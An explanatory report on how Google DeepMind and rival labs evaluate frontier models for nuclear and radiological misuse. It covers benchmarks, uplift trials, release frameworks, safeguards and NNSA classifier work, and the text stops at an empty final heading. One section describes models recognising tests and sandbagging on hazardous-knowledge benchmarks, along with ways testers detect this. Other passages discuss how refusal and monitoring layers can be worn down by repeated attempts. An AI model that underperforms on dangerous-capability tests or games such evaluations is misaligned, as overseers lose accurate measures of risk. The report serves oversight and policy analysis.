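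In its announcement of Gemini 3, Google named some organisations that had early access or made independent assessments, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It did not say which of them, if any, had worked on nuclear risks. Apollo is best known for studying deception by AI models, and Dreadnode for cyber security. Readers therefore could not tell whether the outside nuclear testers were former weapons scientists or general consultants.

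There may be a security reason for this. A physicist known to test Gemini for nuclear risks could attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. Google could protect individuals by naming only their employer or describing their experience in general terms. It could also say how long they had with the model, whether they tested it with its safeguards off, and whether they could publish their disagreements. Testing gives much stronger evidence if experts have three months with an unprotected model than if they have a week with a heavily protected one.

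### Agent tasks

An agent task requires a model to do work instead of describing it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI, in which the research company Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own. In the simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment to check its first findings.

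The nuclear equivalent could be a long task in astrophysics. A model might have to install a published program for simulating stars, find and fix the fault that makes it crash, and compare the results with observations. The task could show whether the model detects its own mistakes, which a multiple-choice test would not.

A small improvement on each step can greatly raise a model's score on a long task. A model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 20-step task will finish about 36 per cent of the time. If a new version raises the chance to 99 per cent, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. A 4-point improvement on an exam could therefore correspond to a 46-point improvement on the task. The arithmetic is rough because real agents can correct mistakes, but it shows why Google DeepMind should not rely on exam scores to predict what an agent can do.

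A simulated task is still easier than physical work in some respects, because equipment does not arrive late or corrode, and the software may give a clear error message when something goes wrong. But a model's success on the task can also understate what a person and the model could do together, because the person can handle the steps where the model fails.

OpenAI has also used unpublished experiments to prevent models from remembering the answer. In its Bio-Probe test, as Turner describes, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics for the test. Google DeepMind could do something similar with unpublished results from fusion or astrophysics laboratories, if the owners agreed and the results were not export-controlled. The weakness would again be the small number of results, since a score of 60 per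 cent on 21 independent yes-or-no questions would have a standard error of nearly 11 points.

### Randomised trials with people

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare the results. Random assignment makes a difference between the groups less likely to come from the volunteers' own abilities.

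OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in biology and published it in January 2024. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The volunteers answered questions and did no laboratory work, so the trial measured only how much GPT-4 helped with information.

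Small trials have wide margins of error too. Suppose 8 of 20 people with Gemini complete a task, compared with 4 of 20 without it. The success rate is 20 points higher with Gemini, but the margin of error on that difference is about 28 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a decrease of about 8 points to an increase of about 48. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 11 to 29 points, and the researchers could be confident that Gemini had helped.

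A headline of "no significant uplift" from such a trial could therefore be misleading, because the result might mean either that the model gave little help or that the trial was too small to detect even a large effect. The margin of error is more informative.

The choice of volunteers is just as important. A trial could define a novice as someone with no science degree, or as someone with a physics degree but no nuclear training, and AI might help those two groups by very different amounts. The trial also measures the effect of AI in general if the comparison group has only a search engine, but measures what the new model adds if that group can use an older chatbot. Two careful studies with different volunteers or comparison groups could therefore produce opposite results because they measure different effects.

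Google DeepMind could run a harmless substitute for a nuclear trial by asking engineering students to repair a faulty simulation of a star, with and without Gemini, and measuring how many succeed and how long they take. This would show how much Gemini helps people use a related skill. It would also test the assumption that an expert can judge uplift by reading an answer.

### Models that recognise a test

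All of these tests rely on the model trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user, or deliberately give wrong answers. Its scores would then understate the risk.

Gemini has some ability to recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to identify the evaluations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and a human baseline of 92 per cent. But the researchers had asked the model to look for tests, so the result does not show how often it considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

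In its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reported cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it recognized it was in an artificial environment. When one situation seemed impossible, its reasoning included "My trust in reality is fading". These cases show that unrealistic tests can affect how a model reasons, but they are not evidence that the model hid any knowledge of weapons.

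Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is easy to produce. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and answer others normally. The models' scores fell on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but stayed much the same on general knowledge. The experiment shows that the models could sandbag when told to, but not that they would do so without instructions.

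Testers have several ways to look for deliberate underperformance. The crudest is to check for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be more than three standard errors lower, which suggests that the model can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 25.

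Testers can also check the same skill in different settings. If Gemini can correct a simulation of ocean currents but repeatedly fails to correct an equally difficult one in a nuclear engineering test, testers need to explain the gap. Proxy questions help here because a question about a star looks much less like a weapons test than a red-teaming conversation about weapons does, so the model has less reason to hold back.

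Two other methods involve changing the model itself. Testers can briefly train it on correct answers to a few of the questions and check whether its scores on the rest rise by more than so little training could explain. They can also make small random changes to the numbers inside it. This normally makes a model worse, but Cameron Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that it could improve the scores of sandbagging models, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance more than their ability.

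A model can also score poorly because its safety training makes it answer nuclear questions vaguely or avoid them. This is not deception, and the company may want ordinary users to get such answers. But the test then does not reliably show what someone could obtain by removing that training, so some companies test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. When Google DeepMind reports a low nuclear score, it should say whether it did the same, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether Gemini lacked the knowledge or was trained not to share it.

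## How test results decide whether Gemini is released

Google can release a model that does alarmingly well on tests of nuclear weapons risk if it judges the safeguards good enough. It makes that judgement under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind has revised three times since May 2024. The latest version the company lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

### From early-warning test to approval

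Google DeepMind calls its tests of dangerous capabilities "early warning evaluations". They target the scenarios in its threat models, so the nuclear expert's questions would be part of them. Assessors combine the results with expert opinion and other evidence to judge how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL) or the lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL).

The alert threshold is set just below a CCL to allow for progress between assessments. Suppose a CCL corresponds to 70 points on a test, models gain 3 points a month, and the company assesses them every four months. An alert at 65 would come too late, because a model that scored 64 could reach 70 two months before its next assessment. The alert would have to be at 58 or lower. Google's real alert thresholds can also draw on experts' opinions, which are harder to project than a score.

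When a model reaches the alert threshold, specialists study it more closely and write a response plan. Most plans centre on new safeguards. But if the specialists decide the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan can include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original test was too easy, though it would also suit a company in a hurry to launch. Google can still release a model that has reached an alert threshold, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025.

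| What the assessors find | What the framework requires before a public release |
|---|---|
| Below both the TCL and the CCL | Nothing further, though Google's ordinary safeguards still apply |
| Alert threshold reached | Closer study of how near the model is to the CCL, and a response plan |
| TCL reached | Safeguards, adequate security, a residual-risk assessment and approval |
| CCL reached | The same as for the TCL, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |

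The residual-risk assessment estimates the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. Assessors can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, what rival models offer, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. If attempts have been rare, the safeguards can be weaker.

No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in about 80 years, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of such an attack were 3 per cent a year, there would be a 9 per cent chance of going 80 years without one. Almost all of those years were also before chatbots existed.

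A safety case is a written argument that safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. For nuclear misuse, it might argue that Gemini refuses nearly all dangerous requests, that monitoring catches most of the rest, and that few of the people who get through could obtain fissile material. Reviewers could challenge each claim separately. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind made the safety case the main assessment for any model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL), but in version 3.1 the safety case supplements the residual-risk assessment.

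The last step before a public release is approval by what Google calls "the appropriate governance function". After release, Google monitors how people use the model, and any important change to the safety case has to go back for review.

### Which versions get a full assessment

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

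Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding the model from the public for now. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A staged release lets a company watch how a small group uses a model before releasing it widely, although a few weeks with selected customers would be unlikely to reveal a nuclear plot.

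A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Assessors decide by looking at the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and they may also run a lighter set of dangerous-capability tests. This saves specialists from repeating months of work for every small update, but the general benchmarks would have to be sensitive enough to reveal an improvement in nuclear engineering.

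How much testing Gemini 4 Carbon needs depends on whether it is a new model or a new version of Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model on 28 October 2026, 15 days after Argon's public release. The framework treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same initial training run. Carbon would therefore need its own full assessment if Google had trained it separately, but might need only the lighter check if Google built it on Argon. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, with entries up to 5 November, included Argon but not Carbon, though Google may have covered Carbon in another document.

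### What counts as severe

Under version 3.1, a model reaches the CBRN CCL if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios come from the threat models. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the CCL even if it is no more helpful than last year's model.

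The TCL covers the same actors. A model reaches it if its uplift creates a "material risk of CBRN attacks" that could cause "significant but not severe" harm.

A nuclear explosion in a city would be severe by any sensible definition. Most dirty bombs would probably belong under the TCL because they would kill few people. But a dirty bomb that closed a port or a financial district for months could cost many billions of dollars, and the framework has no rule for comparing money with lives. California's frontier AI law treats more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as catastrophic, even if nobody dies, so under that standard a large dirty bomb could be in the same category as a nuclear weapon.

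The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies AI companies' safety policies. A commentary by one of its staff, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new TCLs because they lead the company to act before a risk becomes severe, but criticises Google for not explaining what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice. The framework's new glossary does not define either word.

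"Expected harm" is ambiguous too, and a small increase in the chance of an enormous disaster could fall between the CCL and the TCL. In the invented threat model used earlier, an AI model raised expected deaths from nuclear attacks from 500 to 900, and the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. If Google's cut-off for severe harm were 1,000 additional expected deaths, that AI model would not reach the CCL. Read literally, the TCL would not cover it either, because a nuclear explosion would do far more than "significant but not severe" harm.

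The phrase could instead mean that any increase in the chance of a severe attack counts, however small. Then almost any model that is good at physics might reach the CCL, and the threshold would no longer help Google identify the dangerous ones. Assessors presumably interpret the phrase as something between these two readings. A published example with a numerical range would show where, without revealing anything about weapons.

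### States and explosives

The framework does not define "low to medium resourced actors", but the phrase can hardly include a government with reactors and thousands of engineers. Gemini could therefore help a state programme a great deal without reaching the CCL, as long as it gave small groups little help.

One reason to draw the line there is that Google is unlikely to stop a determined state from using some company's model, but might well stop a small group by refusing a request or closing an account. For nuclear weapons, however, the thresholds focus on the people least likely to benefit from better knowledge, because they can rarely get the necessary material.

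Google DeepMind may still study whether Gemini could help states with weapons, as the listing for a nuclear expert suggested. A worrying result would not in itself trigger the CBRN process, but the company could still respond to it. The framework describes its safeguards as a minimum for particular risks, and Google has other safety rules.

The framework's CBRN domain is also narrower than the hiring team's CBRNE remit, which includes explosives. Help with an ordinary bomb would not count towards either CBRN level, however many people the bomb might kill, and Google would have to deal with it under its general safety policies. Help with the explosive in a dirty bomb would still count as part of a radiological threat.

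### Safeguards on the model's users

Google DeepMind divides its protections into deployment mitigations, which limit what users can get from a model, and security mitigations, which protect the model from theft. The deployment mitigations it lists include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring of users' conversations for such requests. Staff can restrict or close accounts, verify users' identities, and fix weaknesses that let people get round the refusals. The company can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report such weaknesses.

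These measures work better together than separately. Suppose refusal training blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a monitoring system blocks 90 per cent of the rest. If the two work independently, 0.5 per cent of requests get through. Someone who tried 200 times would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that each blocked request also carries a 10 per cent chance that Google closes the account. Most persistent users would lose access before they succeeded, and the chance of success falls to about 5 per cent:

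**chance of success before closure = 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.10) ≈ 0.05**

Someone who could open 20 accounts one after another would again have a 62 per cent chance. User verification helps by making the second account harder to get than the first. All these figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failure and may find a method that works repeatedly.

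Nuclear subjects are hard to monitor well because legitimate questions can look like dangerous ones. If one user in 100,000 were dangerous, a filter that flagged every dangerous user and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1,000 innocent users for each dangerous one. Human reviewers would need enough nuclear knowledge to tell them apart. The expert Google DeepMind was seeking could help write the reviewers' instructions.

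Verification could also make Gemini more useful to legitimate specialists. A company might answer questions from a known nuclear laboratory that it would refuse from an anonymous account. Google DeepMind's report on Argon has sections on trusted access, including a scheme called the Fairwind Program, and on the overall coverage of CBRN safeguards. Good coverage would mean that the safeguards respond to the right range of subjects, but it would not show how well they resist someone trying to defeat them.

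For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires these deployment mitigations only when people outside the company can use the model. Google could therefore use a model internally without the mitigations, even if it had reached the CBRN level. The company considers background checks and limits on access enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

### Protecting the weights

Monitoring and refusal training would not restrain someone who stole Gemini's weights. RAND has proposed five security levels for AI weights. Roughly, the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third should stop organised criminals and insiders, and the top two are meant to counter operations by capable states.

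In version 3.0, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level for a model at the CBRN CCL. Version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider threats, searches for signs of tampering in training data, and a 24-hour response team.

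Google DeepMind defends its choice of security level by arguing that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft, and that stricter security slows research. This is reasonable for a lone extremist but less convincing for nuclear weapons, because the governments that could make the best use of technical help may also have the best hackers. Leaving states out of the threshold therefore makes a lower level of security look sufficient.

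Google says its actual security is often stronger than the level it recommends, but the framework also allows weaker security, for example when it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google can even publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Publishing the weights of a model with nuclear knowledge would be a much bigger decision than an ordinary release, because it is irreversible.

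### How biosecurity became CBRN

The first version of the framework, from May 2024, had no nuclear threshold. It covered four areas of risk: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Biosecurity had two CCLs, one for helping non-experts with known biological threats and one for helping people with a doctorate or more develop new ones.

Google DeepMind was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities when it named these subjects as candidates for a later version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 added them. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, dates that version to 4 February 2025. By June 2025 the company was assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro against a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

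Combining the four subjects gave nuclear and radiological risks a formal threshold, but the threshold still reflects its biological origins. In 2024 Google DeepMind justified the level for non-experts by arguing that a lack of knowledge kept many biological threats out of their reach. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is obtaining the material. Combining the subjects also removed the separate level for experts, which would have been a better starting point for thinking about states. Their scientists already know the basics and may need help with harder problems.

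The thresholds have also broadened. Version 2.0 covered low-resourced actors and mass-casualty events. Version 3.0 extended the CCL to medium-resourced actors and replaced mass casualties with severe harm, which could include economic damage. Version 3.1 kept that definition and added the TCL, so a dirty bomb is now much more likely to fall within the thresholds than in early 2025.

Google DeepMind's commitments about timing have become looser. In 2024 it aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right protections were ready, the company planned to pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no fixed testing interval and no equivalent promise of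 a pause, although version 3.1 still makes adequate security a condition of further development.

Some of this is expected, because a fixed multiple of computing power is a poor guide when better training methods can improve a model quickly. Other changes made the text firmer. In version 3.0, the words "for example" came before the conditions for accepting a misuse risk, and version 3.1 removed those words.

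### Who can stop a release

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve the response to an alert: its Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.1's one-paragraph section on governance names none of them. Google DeepMind describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined" and says it has legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating disagreements.

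*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that this leaves out who takes which decision, who can block a release, and what happens when teams disagree. If the nuclear expert thinks Gemini gives dangerous help but a product manager thinks the evidence is thin, and the launch is a week away, the result could depend on whether the expert can take the objection to someone who can delay the launch. Google could publish the job titles of the people who decide without revealing any test results.

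The reporting lines also seem to have changed. ReDI's work closely matches the description of the 90 risk staff who were due to move to Google's policy division in September 2026, so the nuclear expert may work there too. The advertisement still carried DeepMind's name in October, but it could have been out of date, or all or part of ReDI could have stayed at DeepMind.

Moving the testers away from the people who build Gemini could make them more independent, since their managers would no longer be responsible for finishing the model on time. But a policy division's staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and an alarming nuclear finding would make that harder. Testers also need early access to unreleased models and help from the engineers who understand them, which may be easier to get inside DeepMind. The effect of the move depends on whether the testers keep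 that access and can still report bad news directly to those who approve a launch.

### The comparison with rival models

The most contentious part of the residual-risk assessment is the comparison with other companies. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing Gemini is less likely to add much risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because someone refused by Gemini could use that model instead. Withholding Gemini would then do little to prevent an attack and would deprive legitimate users of a useful product.

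This uses a different baseline from the CCL. Suppose a group's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without AI, 3 in 1,000 with either Gemini or a rival's model, and 3.1 in 1,000 with both. Gemini triples the chance of success compared with having no AI, but adds only 0.1 in 1,000 if the rival's model is already available. Gemini could reach the CCL on the first comparison, and Google could use the second to help justify a release.

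If every company reasoned this way, the one with the weakest safeguards would set the standard for the rest. Google's example applies only when the rival's safeguards are worse, so two companies couldn't use each other as an excuse, but both could cite a third. One careless release could then lower the standard for everyone, perhaps permanently if the model's weights were public.

Releasing a second model can add danger even when a similar one is already available. A user could compare the two models' answers and notice mistakes, or switch to the second if the first company improved its safeguards. Google would also need to test the rival model's nuclear abilities with the same private questions, because a general benchmark score would not be good enough evidence.

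Google DeepMind presents AI safety as a public good and argues that some protections are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a fair description of the problem, but it supports common rules more strongly than it supports lowering Google's own standards, because the company is large enough to influence what its competitors treat as normal.

### Google as judge of its own product

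Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also aims for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Some judgement is unavoidable even with fixed numerical rules, because a score of 60 on a nuclear test might be alarming or trivial depending on the questions. However, the company making that judgement also earns money from the release.

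The nuclear industry deals with a similar conflict by separating the roles. The operator of a British nuclear power station writes the safety case for its own reactor, because it knows the plant best, but an independent regulator can refuse permission to run it. At Google, an internal body reviews a safety case that colleagues have written. Engineers have decades of data on how reactors fail, while nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted weapons programmes. Even an independent reviewer would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, but would not have a stake in launching the product.

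Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can involve outside experts and governments where it considers this appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the lack of detail about when outsiders would take part and what they would see, and contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of some risk reports.

The provision for telling governments is narrow too. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The provision would not apply if the company decided that its safeguards were adequate. Google may be unable to check a nuclear finding properly without access to secret information, so it would be better to consult government specialists before deciding whether the risk is under control.

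Publishing test results gives outsiders another way to check the company's judgement, but only if it happens promptly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul, where it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after releasing the model.

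The dispute continued after the fuller technical report came out in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them. Google posted the model card for Argon much more quickly, on 13 October 2026, the day it opened the model to the public, although the first users got access about two weeks earlier.

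## What other AI companies and governments do about nuclear misuse

Google DeepMind hires nuclear experts and judges their findings itself. Anthropic hires them too, but has left the most sensitive testing to the US government. OpenAI rated its models for nuclear risk until 2025. It stopped partly because it believes nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

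### Anthropic's nuclear analysts

In July 2026, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its AI, from financial scams to nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A spokesperson said each job title named the exact harm because this helped the company find the right candidates.

A job board published Anthropic's listing, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), on 12 July. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000, compared with $174,000 to $252,000 for Google DeepMind's nuclear expert. Anthropic would accept an undergraduate degree in physics or a nuclear subject, or relevant experience, whereas Google DeepMind wanted a PhD or its equivalent and experience working with a government laboratory. Anthropic's applicants also needed experience enforcing rules on a large online platform.

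The two jobs have different requirements because they involve different work. Google's expert would write tests, mostly for unreleased models. Anthropic's analyst would investigate what users are doing with Claude, gather evidence, improve the automatic detection of suspicious conversations, and be on call for emergencies. A physicist who writes excellent tests may be bad at deciding urgently whether to close an account. Anthropic also preferred people who understood where the real-world risk lies, including how someone might acquire nuclear material.

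Earlier in the year, Anthropic had looked for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The Jerusalem Post reported that applicants needed to know about dirty bombs and that the salary range was the same as the nuclear analyst's. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare, quoted by DIGIT, asked whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle information about such weapons, and complained that no treaty covers the work and that it happens "out of sight". Her complaint about oversight is fair, but a company can employ someone who understands weapons without giving that knowledge to its model, and Anthropic found a way to avoid holding nuclear secrets at all.

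### Testing Claude in a top-secret environment

Classification law prevents Anthropic from seeing much of the information a thorough nuclear test would need, so the company gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) access to its model in a top-secret environment. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet there in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic arranged this through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, which runs separate data centres for classified government work. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment.

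Under this arrangement, government experts can ask questions based on secret knowledge and recognise a correct answer without showing either to the company. A former weapons designer marking Gemini's answers at Google could not safely do that. The disadvantage is that Anthropic learns little about what its model got right, so it could find out that its model was a concern without finding out exactly why. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear tests of its own, received only high-level metrics and guidance from NNSA, and did not publish the results.

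The testing was also slow. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The results could improve later safeguards but came too late to affect the decision to release that model.

### How the nuclear classifier works

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a low enough level of secrecy to share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier, which labels conversations roughly the way a spam filter labels email.

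NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, which it generated from NNSA's examples. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

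The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly how many of the prompts were harmful, because every mistake must have been a harmful prompt that the classifier missed:

**share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%**

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and only 80 harmless. It is encouraging that none of the 80 caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, which would mean 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The real rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it. If Anthropic also reused the same prompts after each round of changes, the scores would be somewhat inflated.

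By August 2025 the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some people who were only discussing current affairs. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately worrying, however, so this was an easier test than a real attacker might present.

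Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the whole effort security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good argument against the fear that Claude might reveal a secret bomb design, but a weaker one against the fear that it could help with the ordinary, non-secret engineering in a weapons programme. The classifier can also flag a dangerous user even if Claude's answers are useless, provided that somebody follows up the alert, which would be part of the nuclear analyst's job.

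Anthropic said it would share its method with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build something similar with NNSA. Google is a member and could do this for Gemini.

### Anthropic's break with the US government

Anthropic soon entered a dispute with the government, unrelated to the partnership, after refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

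Anthropic fought the blacklisting in court, and relations gradually improved, according to Gizmodo. Then in June the government issued an export-control order that led the company to disable its two newest models. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the models became available again on 1 July.

It is unclear whether NNSA's testing of Claude continued after this. Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so an order to federal agencies would not have switched it off. But without NNSA the company would struggle to keep the list of warning signs up to date, and as of May 2025 it had no nuclear tests of its own. The hiring in July may have been partly a response, although Anthropic was also recruiting people to work on many other kinds of harm at the time.

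### Why OpenAI ranks nuclear risk below biology

OpenAI once tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category, which it rated from low to critical in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. To test its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version that it had not trained to refuse. A senior member of its national security team found them, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. Google disclosed less about the nuclear testers of Gemini 3 Pro.

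OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes biological and chemical capabilities a "Tracked Category", so OpenAI measures them before every major release and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are only a "Research Category". OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model can give meaningful help, but it has not set High and Critical thresholds for them as it has for biology.

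OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. It does not specify which of these criteria nuclear risk fails, but it argues that the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem "outside a classified context". The first two points make an attack less plausible, and the third makes the risk hard to measure.

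The third point is a poor reason for giving nuclear risk a lower priority, because a risk can be both large and hard to measure. Anthropic had already dealt with the same difficulty by letting NNSA test Claude in a classified environment. OpenAI had a similar opportunity. In January 2025 it announced that its models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI's point about physical barriers is better, though it applies less to states and to dirty bombs.

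A dirty bomb might also fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One that killed ten people and caused $10 billion in damage would fall far short. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. The blogger thezvi nevertheless objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading key risks.

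OpenAI's second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to satisfy regulators and published in May 2026. It covers all four CBRN risks and sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It has three tiers of CBRN capability, but the second covers only help with "known biological or chemical threats", and the examples in the third are biological. A model that gave a novice a great deal of help with a dirty bomb would not clearly fit either tier. OpenAI could fix this by adding a nuclear and radiological example to each tier, in the same general terms it already uses for biology.

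When it published these rules, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's new models on cyber security, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was also hiring a researcher for biological and chemical risks on a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, well above what Anthropic offered its nuclear analyst.

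The ranking could still change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. But the reasons concerned hacking: in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its own Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber security.

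### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other large developers publish less. The late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute covered eight companies' disclosures about biological and chemical testing. Meta had reported that experts tested whether Llama 4 could help attackers, but gave no details of scope or method. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has thresholds for cyber security and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for nuclear weapons. xAI had published Grok 4's scores on biology and chemistry benchmarks.

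The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A third Chinese company, Z.ai, said only that it ran its final safety evaluations on the version of GLM-4.6 that it released. These findings are a year old, and the companies may run tests they do not publish. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024, lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. China also has weapons laboratories, which could test Chinese models in secret as NNSA tested Claude.

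### What government testers do

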